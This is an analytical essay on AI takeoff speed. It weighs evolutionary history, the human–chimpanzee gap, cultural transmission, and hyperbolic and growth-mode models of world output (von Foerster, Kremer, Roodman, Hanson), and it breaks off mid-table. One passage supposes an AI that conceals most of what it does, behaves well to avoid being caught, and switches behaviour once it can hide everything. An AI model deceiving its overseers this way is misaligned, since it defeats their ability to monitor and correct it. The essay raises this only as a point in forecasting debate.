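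Hanson's evidence from human history is better. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to increase harvests, so it is much more likely that farming led to writing. He also found that humans, farming and industry had each raised growth rates by similar amounts, although the ranking puts humans well above farming and industry.

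Hanson asked why we should expect a future change to the search process to cause a speed-up if past speed-ups had so little to do with such changes. And an AI that can change its own design may not know which changes would help.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into his words and was measuring the wrong thing. In *Observing Optimization*, he imagines a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy. It replaces the old wolves, but if the supply of prey is fixed, there will be about 9% fewer wolves, even though evolution has found a better design. He would rather measure how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one after conditions change, but admits that relating this to the fossil record is difficult.

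Complexity is also hard to measure. Yudkowsky cites the biologist George Williams, who pointed out that the supposedly simple liver fluke has a far more complicated life cycle than a frog.

This is a good defence against Hanson's test, but it makes the theory very hard to check. The theory is compatible with a large innovation that doesn't change the search process, and with a change to the search process that leaves no trace in the rocks. Hanson commented that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his concepts to the historical record, he hoped there were other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky answered that rough questions, such as whether the curves fall in "the narrow range" that would allow a gradual takeoff, need less precise data.

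But judging whether that range is narrow requires an estimate of how strongly improvements in an AI would lead to further improvements, and the exchange about the history of life doesn't provide one. Yudkowsky gave good reasons not to extend old trends with confidence, but they don't show that a sudden jump has a probability above 10%. The growth of past economies also can't justify Hanson's figure of less than 1%, because it is weak evidence about a process in which the AI doing the research is also what gets improved.

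### Innovations that leak

Hanson also used biology to argue about who would gain from a breakthrough. In *Friendliness Factors*, he notes that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while the first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads. He attributes the difference mainly to how easily innovations leak.

Chimpanzees couldn't get a gene for a better brain from early humans, whereas people can copy each other's methods even across languages and cultures. Hanson therefore expected a leading AI project's rivals to stay close behind it.

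The contrast is too simple for microbes, which often acquire genes from distant relatives, but it works much better for animals, the case Hanson needed.

Yudkowsky replied that people couldn't copy an AI's improvements the way they copy a plough, because nobody can install a better algorithm in their own brain. Hanson then asked why the improvements wouldn't spread to other AIs. The barrier between AIs and people resembles the one between species, which supports Yudkowsky. But how much improvements spread between AIs would depend on how well developers keep secrets and how similar their systems are, and the history of evolution can't help us estimate either.

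Hanson's favourite human example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for building computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse and also showed early versions of email and hypertext. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without dominating anything. Hanson thought this happened because tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few big ideas, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

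Yudkowsky thought the feedback had been too weak, since a computer mouse doesn't design better mice. He suggested that things might have gone differently if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. The failure is some evidence that a head start in tools that help people build better tools isn't enough, but very little evidence about tools that can improve themselves.

Leakage matters much more to whether one project could get far ahead of the others than to how long a takeoff would last. It might even shorten the takeoff, since under hyperbolic growth separate groups speed up once they can copy one another. If AI developers copied each other freely, perhaps no single system would ever get far ahead, but the world as a whole could still change within a few years, which is close to what Hanson expected.

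## Does the human lineage show that slow evolution can end in a fast jump?

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago. Animals with brains had already existed for more than 500 million years, and none had developed anything like science or industry. Today there are more than eight billion humans and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. If evolution moved slowly for so long and then produced such a large change, AI research might also make modest progress for decades and then jump. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes this comparison as the usual evidence for discontinuous progress in AI.

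The human example is appealing partly because the biological difference between humans and chimpanzees looks so small, but we can't tell from the percentage of matching DNA how much the design of the brain changed. *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025) puts the match between similar stretches of the two genomes at about 98.6%. That still leaves 44 million differences, or about 22 million mutations in each lineage, and most mutations have no effect on survival.

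Humans also became powerful long after their brains had done most of their growing. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and has farmed for only the last 4% of that time. Two changes therefore need explaining, one from an ape's brain to a human brain and the other from small bands of foragers to an industrial civilisation. Much of the disagreement is about which change AI would repeat.

### Growing brains and rising returns

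Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the human lineage to estimate how much a mind gains by using its improvements to become bigger, faster or better designed. He starts from the fact that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system or muscle. He argues that selection should adjust brain size until a little extra energy helps survival and reproduction about as much in the brain as anywhere else in the body.

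Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy. If more thinking brought little benefit, selection would then favour a smaller brain. But our ancestors' brains grew, and ours are now about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better brain designs made extra brain tissue more valuable. Similarly, people sometimes consume more of a resource in total when they can use it more efficiently, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

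A simple scaling law would instead make ability a fixed function of brain size. Suppose ability equals the quality of the design times the square root of size. Quadrupling brain size then doubles ability. If the design also becomes three times as good, ability rises sixfold, and someone who looked only at size would wrongly conclude that ability grows faster than size does. Yudkowsky thinks design improved along with size in our lineage. He reasons that selection can enlarge an organ quickly, so if size had been enough, evolving humans from *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, should have taken much less time. Because design matters too, he sees no point in predicting AI's arrival from computing power alone.

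The record is evidence against the idea that every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, since human intelligence evolved without a hundredfold increase in brain size, but it doesn't give a growth rate. Yudkowsky admits he can't tell how much to conclude from a mere fourfold increase, partly because difficult births may have limited head size. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than living people. If people preferred the cleverest mates, being slightly more intelligent could have led to many more offspring. Competition for mates would then have made brains grow, even if the extra intelligence did little to solve other problems.

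Selection on intelligence may also have become much stronger over time, in which case a few million years could contain an enormous amount of it. Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that it can't hide sharply falling returns, because brain evolution would have slowed drastically if each improvement had been worth much less than the last. A mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2·ln(N)/s generations to do so in a population of size N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations, while one with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes about 8,750 generations.

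He adds that falling returns would have given other species time to catch up. That follows only if those species were under similar pressure to become more intelligent, and there is little reason to think chimpanzees were.

Yudkowsky also applies the evolutionary record to AI engineering. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce *Homo erectus*, then less than two million more to produce *Homo sapiens*, so he would be astonished if engineers needed eighty years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus* and another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*. His argument assumes that AI passes through similar stages. But AI acquired language earlier in its development than our lineage did, and a program can now write fluently while lacking physical skills that any ape has. Yudkowsky allowed that engineers might match *Homo erectus* on most problems without building anything like its brain.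 If they did, the short time between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens* would be a poor guide to how long engineers would need for the same step.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that chimpanzees are bad at technology mainly because evolution never selected them for it. Selection can't favor a trait for its future benefits, and it acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. An ability that selection doesn't favor can stay near zero for a very long time and then rise quickly once it starts to improve fitness.

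AI developers select for usefulness all along, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise much more smoothly. He expects someone to build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI, and profit from it, before anyone builds the powerful one. By his definition, a takeoff lasting a few years could still count as slow.

A reader commenting on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo about Christiano's argument, gave the example of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra after years of physics and learns it much faster than a beginner would. A graph of the physicist's knowledge of algebra would show a sudden jump that a graph of their knowledge of physics would not, because they hadn't been trying to learn algebra before.

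Christiano also pointed out that his explanation limits how much we can learn from the human case. Suppose there was a 25% chance that evolution's neglect would produce a jump like ours even if intelligence normally improves smoothly. Then seeing the jump can multiply the odds that intelligence is inherently jumpy by at most four. The chance would have to be below about 9% for the jump to multiply those odds by eleven, which is how far apart Hanson's and Yudkowsky's 2008 odds of a sudden AI jump were.

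When the two men discussed the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky agreed that evolution hadn't been selecting for technology, but thought this made the human case more telling. Selection shaped our ancestors' brains for tasks such as making hand axes and outwitting one another, and much the same brains later proved capable of nuclear physics. So a fairly small change to an ape's brain can improve its abilities across a huge range of tasks. In his view, this is a fact about which minds are possible, and it holds whatever process produces them. He added that chimpanzees share most of our brain's design but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world.

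Human brains show that such a design is possible, but not what else developers will have built by the time they find one. Christiano's explanation also predicts that chimpanzees would have little technology, because partial progress towards advanced technology would not have helped them, so selection didn't favour it. But a company can sell a program that does a tenth of an engineer's work. The missing intermediate stages in our lineage are therefore weak evidence that AI will skip them.

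Yudkowsky conceded that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability, and that the first general AI might well be weaker than a human. He also noted that AI training picks up shallow patterns from large amounts of data much faster than evolution can encode them in genes, so AI may progress more smoothly.

Christiano predicted in the same discussion that poor coding assistants would lead to slightly better ones, and that these would speed up programming considerably before any takeoff. Coding assistants have since improved year by year and come into wide use. This is some evidence for his view, but it isn't decisive, because Yudkowsky also expected useful systems to appear before dangerous ones.

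Ngo split Christiano's reply into two claims. He gave a 50% chance to the first, that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture throughout, and 30% to the second, that developers will continually pursue whatever makes AI more capable. A reader multiplied these to get a 15% chance that both are true, and asked why Ngo hadn't moved strongly towards Yudkowsky. Ngo answered that after so many steps of argument about an analogy, he was no longer confident that they were asking the right questions.

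His doubt about the second claim matters more for AI. Developers might neglect a simple improvement for years, much as evolution did, while their computers get faster, and then make a large jump when they notice it. Christiano's argument also applies only to abilities that developers reward. One exception Yudkowsky had in mind is concealment. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing might behave well to avoid being caught, then suddenly change its behaviour once it could hide everything, even if its ability to hide things had improved gradually.

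### Learning that outlives the learner

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) attributes the jump to culture. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields and the methods for keeping it safe stop working. Pope argues that animals learn constantly during their lives but that this learning dies with them, so only genetic changes accumulate across generations. Humans pass on part of what they learn, so their knowledge accumulates too.

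Pope illustrates the difference with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of those updates survive in the culture, that is more than 100,000 for each step of natural selection. He concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

This treats a small change in one brain as equal to a shift in the genes of a whole population, so the figure is only an illustration. It also makes early human history puzzling, because our ancestors were making stone tools more than two million years before farming, and for most of that time the tools changed very slowly. Culture probably began to change quickly only as people got better at passing on what they had learned.

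On Pope's account, the jump was large because so much learning had previously gone to waste. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They use most of their computing power on one large training run, instead of training millions of small systems and deleting them. They usually train each new model from scratch, but reusing the old computation wouldn't help much. If every run uses ten times as much computing power as the last, all the earlier runs together used only 11% as much as the newest one. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AIs speed up AI research or gather their own training data, though he expects it to be less abrupt than the human jump.

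Other animals have culture too. Young chimpanzees learn from their elders how to crack nuts and fish for termites, so culture alone doesn't explain why human knowledge builds up so much more. Ngo considered three explanations. He gave 40% to the idea that culture isn't very useful until a species' other abilities are good enough, 45% to the idea that evolution failed to select for it, and 15% to the idea that the necessary skills are complex and hard to evolve.

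The first of these would produce a jump even under steady selection. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes along a chain of about ten individuals before someone gets it wrong. At 95% the chain is twice as long, and at 99% ten times as long. Small improvements in copying can therefore make culture much more useful. One commenter replied that easy skills, such as catching a fish, survive poor copying, while harder ones, such as building a house, don't. The number of skills a species keeps might then rise gradually as copying improves. Computers can already copy a trained model exactly, so AI has no such threshold left to cross.

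Culture also may not have been enough without better brains. In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested that chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly from one brain to another would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. Some scientists also achieve far more than colleagues who can read the same books. If individual reasoning matters this much, culture was only part of the cause of the jump.

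It is also unclear whether sharing knowledge has already brought all the gains it can. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs might copy a brilliant researcher thousands of times and exchange whole skills, which humans can't do. He acknowledged that going from no shared knowledge to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot. But the printing press came long after speech and writing, and he took the industrial revolution that followed it as a sign that later improvements in sharing can still be very valuable.

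Current AI also has room to keep more of what it learns. What a model works out during a task usually doesn't change the model unless developers later train on the record. Better ways of keeping that knowledge could speed up progress, but nobody has shown that they would recover nearly as much as Pope says evolution wasted.

Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the human jump, and AI development lacks that cause, we shouldn't cite evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that the same standard would rule out almost every comparison with the past. That is a fair objection to such a broad rule. Evolution can still illustrate how one bottleneck may hide a lot of unused ability. But the illustration doesn't make it more likely that AI has such a bottleneck, and we would need evidence from AI development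 to show that it does.

### Testing the comparison

Four questions help to decide how much any event in evolution can tell us about AI.

| Question | Human lineage | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| What does the process select for? | Surviving offspring | Training scores, then usefulness to developers and customers |
| What carries the gains forward? | Genes, and later culture as well | Code, trained models, data and published research |
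| How many comparable jumps do we know of? | One | No agreed example |
| Would anyone be asking if the jump had not happened? | No | Yes |

With only one case, we can't tell a typical result from a fluke. Yudkowsky takes our lack of rivals as evidence that returns to intelligence don't fall quickly. If they did, he would expect several species to be nearly equal in intelligence, just as many species are poisonous and none has taken over the world by being far more poisonous than the others. But Neanderthals came close to us in brain size, and they disappeared as our species spread. Elephants and sperm whales have much larger brains than ours but no technology, so someone who studied their lineages instead would conclude that a brain can grow very large without any jump.

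As with complex cells, the fact that the jump happened here doesn't show that it was probable. Yudkowsky argues that this selection effect can't make the final stretch from apes to humans look much easier than it was, because that stretch was too short to be a hard step. If there were five hard steps in 5.6 billion years, a given one would have only about a 0.6% chance of taking less than seven million years. Counting from the first apes, around 25 million years ago, raises this to about 2%. The jump could still have been fairly lucky. A change with an average wait of 50 million years is far too easy to count as a hard step, but it has only a 13% chance of happening within seven million.

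Even if AI were similar in all these respects, we would still need a way to convert evolutionary time into research time. The simplest way is to keep the proportions the same. Animals have had brains for about 600 million years, and AI research began about seventy years ago.

| What counts as the jump | Time it took | Same share of seventy years |
|---|---|---|
| Everything since the split from chimpanzees | 6 million years | 8 months |
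| The whole history of *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years | 13 days |
| Everything since the start of farming | 10,000 years | 10 hours |

Yudkowsky made a similar conversion from evolutionary time to AI research time in 2021, when he suggested that an AI mediocre at improving itself might appear only a month before one that was great at it. The result of such a conversion depends almost entirely on when one starts counting the jump, and there is no reason to expect the proportions of human evolution to carry over to AI.

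Counting generations is more informative, because genes can't spread faster than organisms reproduce. Six million years contain 240,000 generations of 25 years each. That gave natural selection enough time for about 270 mutations with a 3% advantage to spread one after another, or many more if they spread at the same time. The 10,000 years since farming began contain only 400 generations, less than half the number one such mutation needs to spread. Some genes did change in that time, including those that let adults digest milk, but people's brains hardly changed during this fastest part of the human jump.

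## Does one accelerating curve fit human economic history?

Population can be compared across all of human history because the unit is always one person, whereas the history of life has no such common unit. Economists have also estimated output, though it is harder to compare across millennia. If a single hyperbola fits these records from the first farmers to the present, the slow growth of the ancient world and the fast growth that came later are parts of the same curve. A harder test is whether anyone could have predicted the later growth from the early data.

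### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed merely to repeat one another. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills up, because they compete for food. But people can communicate and work together, so the three authors guessed that a larger human population would grow faster. They fitted the resulting hyperbolic equation to the estimates and got

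N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The growth exponent B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so the growth rate rises almost exactly in proportion to population, and each doubling takes about half the time remaining. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%. It becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

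The forecast applied only if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Science News omitted that condition from its 1960 headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026*. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman takes the date, a Friday the 13th, as a sign that the authors were partly joking. The table compares their formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

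| Date | Formula (billions of people) | Actual (billions of people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| Early October 2026 | about 1,600 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years the forecast looked too low. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts population above the forecast even in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, though in the figures above, actual and forecast population were about level by then.

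The growth rate had fallen below the one the formula implied much earlier. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula implied only 1.7%, and then halved over the next fifty years. The formula implied 2.1% by 1980 and 4% by 2002. Population kept up with the curve until the 1990s only because earlier growth had put it ahead, so a comparison of totals would have revealed the failure more than a decade late.

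The curve failed because people had fewer children, not because food ran out. Von Foerster and colleagues had expected technology to keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations. They wanted governments to hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. The average number of children per woman fell by half, from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20, without the worldwide control system they had in mind.

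The formula also fails when extended far enough into the past. It gives a plausible 200,000 people a million years ago but puts the first single human about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted that the equation loses its meaning where people could not communicate, so even on their account the hyperbola covers only part of the slow start.

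They also claimed that earlier rulers could have made nearly the same forecast from the population figures of their own times: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Those errors are about a quarter of the time then left until the predicted date for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and a seventh for Napoleon. But each ruler would have needed to know the form of the equation in advance. The errors also measure only how close each forecast would have been to a date calculated in 1960, not to an observed event.

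### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave a fuller explanation of why population growth might speed up. A larger population produces more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea at once. Better techniques then raise harvests. In a poor society, more food means more surviving children, until income per person is back near subsistence. The larger population then produces more ideas, and the cycle repeats.

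A simple version shows where the hyperbola comes from. Suppose the amount of land is fixed, so that output is A·P^(2/3), where A is the level of technology and P is the population. Output per person is then A/P^(1/3). If output per person always returns to subsistence, P must grow in proportion to A³, so 1% better technology supports about 3% more people. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, the growth rate of population is too, and B is 1.

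The result still holds if ideas get harder to find. Suppose each person adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to P/A, and since A is proportional to P^(1/3), population grows at a rate proportional to P^(2/3). B falls to about 0.67, but growth is still hyperbolic.

Roodman reports that Kremer tested the idea on a population series covering a million years up to 1960 and estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. This roughly agrees with the 1960 forecast, but the agreement adds little evidence because the two cover overlapping periods and share some data.

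The researcher Ben Garfinkel, who wrote *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, thinks the mechanism leaves out too much. He argues that if population were what mattered, a world of foragers with today's population would soon innovate faster than we do, though he admits this example stretches the theory unfairly. Roodman replied that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that more people also means more societies trying out different arrangements. His reply makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because almost any cause of growth can then count as technology.

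The cycle also requires people to turn extra output into extra children. They mostly did until about 1800, but over the next two centuries output grew faster than population, incomes rose and families eventually got smaller. Demographers call the move from high birth and death rates to low ones the *demographic transition*. One explanation, from the economist Oded Galor, is that advanced production makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. New ideas then raise incomes instead of population. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

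This meant that new ideas no longer led to more people, though more people may still have led to more ideas. A richer economy can spend more on research, machines and schooling, and these might provide the feedback that larger families once did. Roodman therefore modelled output rather than population.

### A hyperbola with accidents

Roodman wrote the paper in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026, with data that still end in 2019. The main series has 36 figures for gross world product, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when four million people each produced $400 a year at 1990 prices, to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

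Roodman's equation adds a random shock at every instant and lets each shock affect all later growth. For example, a plague that delays the invention of the wheel also delays everything that depends on the wheel. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated each figure's distance from it as a separate error. Random shocks mean that y^(−B), which falls steadily to zero under the plain hyperbolic equation, can rise as well as fall, and output becomes infinite if y^(−B) reaches zero.

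Roodman chose the form of the shocks so that this quantity follows a process whose probabilities he could calculate exactly. Financial economists use the same process to model interest rates. But B then affects the size of the shocks as well as the trend, so the model may misjudge how much chance affected history.

| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Output since 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
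| Output since 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Output since 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, but ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | about 0.5 | 2175 |

Roodman prefers the estimate of 0.55, which has a standard error of 0.05, partly because it leaves out the period before language, when ideas may have spread no faster than genes. The 95% range for its median explosion year is 2031 to 2063. That range reflects only uncertainty about the parameters, not the chance events that could bring the explosion well before or after the median, or the possibility that the equation is wrong.

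The estimate using data to 2000 gives a reason for caution about the predicted date of the explosion. It put the explosion 31 years away, in 2031, while the estimate using data to 2019 puts it 28 years away, in 2047. The predicted date therefore moved 16 years later over a period of 19 years.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. The equation assumes that people keep investing the same share of output even if their circumstances change drastically, and it ignores the limited energy available on Earth. In one simulation with several inputs, he let natural resources grow slowly by themselves but shrink as production used them. The extra resources brought the explosion forward by about a thousand years, but the resources ran out as it approached, and output fell to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. It might grow far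 faster, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse.

He also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. When every input to production depends on output, standard growth models almost never settle at a constant positive rate. Economists usually get a constant rate by assuming that some input, such as technology or population, grows steadily for reasons outside the model. This is a good reason not to assume that growth must stay at 2% or 3% a year, but it doesn't show that growth will accelerate. Davidson, whose report for Open Philanthropy builds on this work, calls explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

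How soon the singularity arrives depends heavily on whether ideas are getting harder to find. Under some simplifying assumptions, Roodman's B of 0.55 implies that a given investment in technology adds about as much as it used to, or slightly more. US data since 1930 suggest that it adds much less. With Roodman's version of the estimate from those data, the same formula gives a B of about 0.15. Growth would still accelerate, but from 3% a year it would take about 220 years to reach the singularity instead of 61.

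### Predicting later output from earlier output

A curve can fit twelve thousand years of data even if people at the time could not have used it to predict what came next. To test the model's predictions, Roodman fitted it only to the data before each date, simulated many possible futures and checked where the actual outcome fell among them.

Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the outcomes simulated from data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data by then included the beginning of the industrial revolution. All four observations since 1990 have been low relative to the simulated outcomes.

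If the model were right, outcomes would be spread evenly across the percentiles of its forecasts, with no runs of high or low values. The chance of three in a row landing above the 90th percentile, among the fourteen forecasts in the test, would be about 1%. The model underestimated growth when industry was spreading and overestimated it later. These errors largely cancel over the whole period, which is why the curve appears to fit well on a long-run chart, where the industrial revolution is only a small deviation.

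Even someone who knew the equation and its parameters could not have predicted from the slow start when the explosion would come. Roodman ran simulations from 10,000 BCE using parameter values fitted to the whole record. The median explosion year was 1527, but a few early accidents were enough to move the date by thousands of years. In a sample of twenty simulated histories, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others had still not done so by 5000 CE.

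### How much can the ancient figures show?

Garfinkel argues that the data are too poor to show even that growth was accelerating before modern times. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. When he fitted the hyperbolic equation to population data up to 1700, the range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which is compatible with slowing, steady or considerably accelerating growth.

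Roodman objected that Garfinkel's essay often tests whether B is 1, as Kremer's theory implies, even though any B above zero eventually produces a singularity. Garfinkel accepted the objection. His range excludes the B of about 1 from the 1960 forecast, but Roodman's 0.55 falls only just outside it.

The evidence for acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for 1 CE. Paul Christiano, who defended the continuous curve in the discussion below the essay, supposed that population grew fivefold between then and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years. By common estimates it grew only about fortyfold, so growth must have sped up. But if population merely doubled between 1 CE and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase, which is close enough to the estimates to leave little sign of acceleration. Christiano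 agreed that the figure for 1 CE could easily be wrong by enough to matter.

Roodman checked whether errors in the ancient data would change the result. Lowering all the figures, with the oldest lowered most, moved the median explosion year from 2047 to 2050, and raising them in the same way moved it to 2043. However, this check shifts all the old figures in the same direction, while Garfinkel's objection is about errors that differ from one date to another, such as a figure for 1 CE that is too low when the others are right. The check also uses modern data, which make up most of the evidence for acceleration.

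Christiano gave less weight than Garfinkel to the loss of the ancient evidence. He measured history in doublings of output instead of years. Output doubled about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500, and about eight times between 1500 and 2019. On this view, thousands of years with almost no growth are weak evidence for or against acceleration, because they contain so few doublings.

Garfinkel instead favours a single change in the pace of growth around the industrial revolution. Farming societies ran on muscle, wood and wind, most of their people had no schooling, and organised research contributed almost nothing to growth. Industrial societies differ in all these respects. Christiano answered that having so many causes makes a sudden change less likely, since causes that vary independently would add up to a gradual change. Garfinkel replied that the causes may not be independent. He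 draws on the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which a trade boom raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal then made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines.

The physicist Victor Yakovenko also divides the population record into periods, with slow exponential growth at first and hyperbolic growth only from about 1700. A single underlying law could produce both. If the growth rate is a small constant plus a term that rises with population, the constant dominates while there are few people, and growth looks exponential. Roodman's equation allows for such a constant, although his fit to the million-year series gave a slightly negative one. But if a constant dominated growth until 1700, the early record would have contained almost no information about the acceleration that followed.

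### Productivity that grows by equal steps

The data on recent growth are much better, and they don't look hyperbolic. Total factor productivity measures how much output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Economists normally assume that it grows exponentially. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares this assumption with additive growth, in which productivity rises by about the same amount each year.

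If US productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. Its annual growth rate was therefore 2.5% at first, 1.25% after forty years, when productivity had doubled, and 1% after sixty. In the hyperbolic equation, B for productivity is −1, which means the growth rate is inversely proportional to the level of productivity.

They tested the two models on US data from 1890 to 2022, using the data available at each date to forecast productivity ten years ahead. The results up to 1960 were inconclusive. After that, the additive model did so much better that its estimated probability approached 100%, even for someone who initially strongly favoured exponential growth. It also did better in most of the 23 countries they examined, where the exponential model's errors were 30% to 60% larger.

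This is strong evidence against steady acceleration in modern productivity, but it covers only 130 years. Additive growth also can't have held for long before that. Projecting backwards at 0.025 a year puts US productivity at zero in 1907, so the yearly step must have been smaller in the past. Jones and colleagues find that it more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950. Productivity growth could still have accelerated over longer periods through occasional increases in the step. The comparison also doesn't rule out growth that curves upwards more gently than an exponential.

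Additive productivity is compatible with Kremer's account. If each person adds a fixed amount to technology and population still responds to harvests, growth is hyperbolic with a B of about 0.67. Once population stops responding, the same stream of ideas produces slowing growth. In modern times, the number of researchers has risen a great deal while the yearly addition to productivity has stayed about the same, so each researcher now seems to add less rather than a fixed amount.

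Roodman's paper partly answers this by noting that we can't completely rule out that the steady growth of the last two centuries is a temporary departure from the long-run curve. But all the best data come from those two centuries, and the evidence for the curve comes largely from the least reliable data.

### What could people in 1 CE or 1700 have known?

Rome and Han China both took censuses, but nobody in 1 CE had an estimate of world population ten thousand years earlier. Even with the modern estimates, about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 170 million in 1 CE, they could not have determined B, because a hyperbola with any value of B can be drawn through both points.

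| B | Growth in the century after 1 CE | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | never |
| 0.25 | 6% | about 6400 CE |
| 0.5 | 12% | about 1800 CE |
| 1 | 71% | about 240 CE |

To choose among these, our forecaster would have needed to know how fast world population was growing at the time. Distinguishing steady growth from a B of 0.5 would have meant telling 4% growth a century from 12%, and even modern scholars put the margin of error for world population in 1 CE at 75%. A Roman could reasonably have concluded that growth was slow, but could have inferred almost nothing about whether it would stay that way.

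In 1700 the world had about 610 million people. Fitting the curve to this and the two earlier estimates gives a B of about 0.26 and a singularity around 6000 CE. But if the population in 1 CE was only 100 million, B is about 0.45 and the singularity comes around 3000. If it was 300 million, growth had not accelerated at all and there is no singularity.

All three forecasts would have been far too slow. In the most explosive one, world population growth would have reached 2.1% a year in about 2940, but it reached that rate in 1968. Someone in 1700 who fitted a hyperbola to output instead of population would have done better, but would still have thought the industrial revolution unlikely. Roodman's test gave about a one in twenty chance of output as high as that of 1820. That person also could not have known that population growth would peak in the twentieth century and then fall.

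## Did growth instead come in separate stages, each faster than the last?

Roodman's single curve underestimated growth while industry was spreading and overestimated it later. An economy that jumped from one steady growth rate to a faster one would produce errors of this kind. Hanson (2000) modelled history this way in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He divided it into *growth modes*, which are long periods of roughly exponential growth, each with its own doubling time.

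### Hunting, farming and industry

In the May 2000 version of the paper, Hanson used 54 estimates of world output over two million years, measured by how many people that output could support at subsistence. Most came from Brad DeLong, who had estimated early output from population. For the time before 10,000 BCE, Hanson substituted two newer population estimates: about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. If there were four million people by 10,000 BCE, population doubled about every 220,000 years up to 750,000 BCE and about every 250,000 years after that. These similar rates are consistent with steady growth, but two intervals are a very weak test of growth over two million years.

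The simplest version of the model adds exponentials together:

y = a₁·2^(t/τ₁) + a₂·2^(t/τ₂) + …

Each term has a starting size a and a doubling time τ. A slow term can be the largest for a very long time, but a faster one eventually overtakes it, and total output then grows at the faster rate.

Hanson needed four terms for a good fit, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no recognisable kind of economy. It seemed to be there only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a plain sum allows. He therefore tried a second formula, known as a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combination:

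y = (x₁^a + x₂^a)^(1/a)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the old and new modes, and overall growth is an average of their growth rates, weighted in proportion to x₁^a and x₂^a. If a is 1, the total is simply x₁ + x₂. A larger a makes the switch between modes more sudden, and a value close to zero makes it very slow.

| Mode | Doubling time (sum) | Largest from | Doubling time (CES) | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
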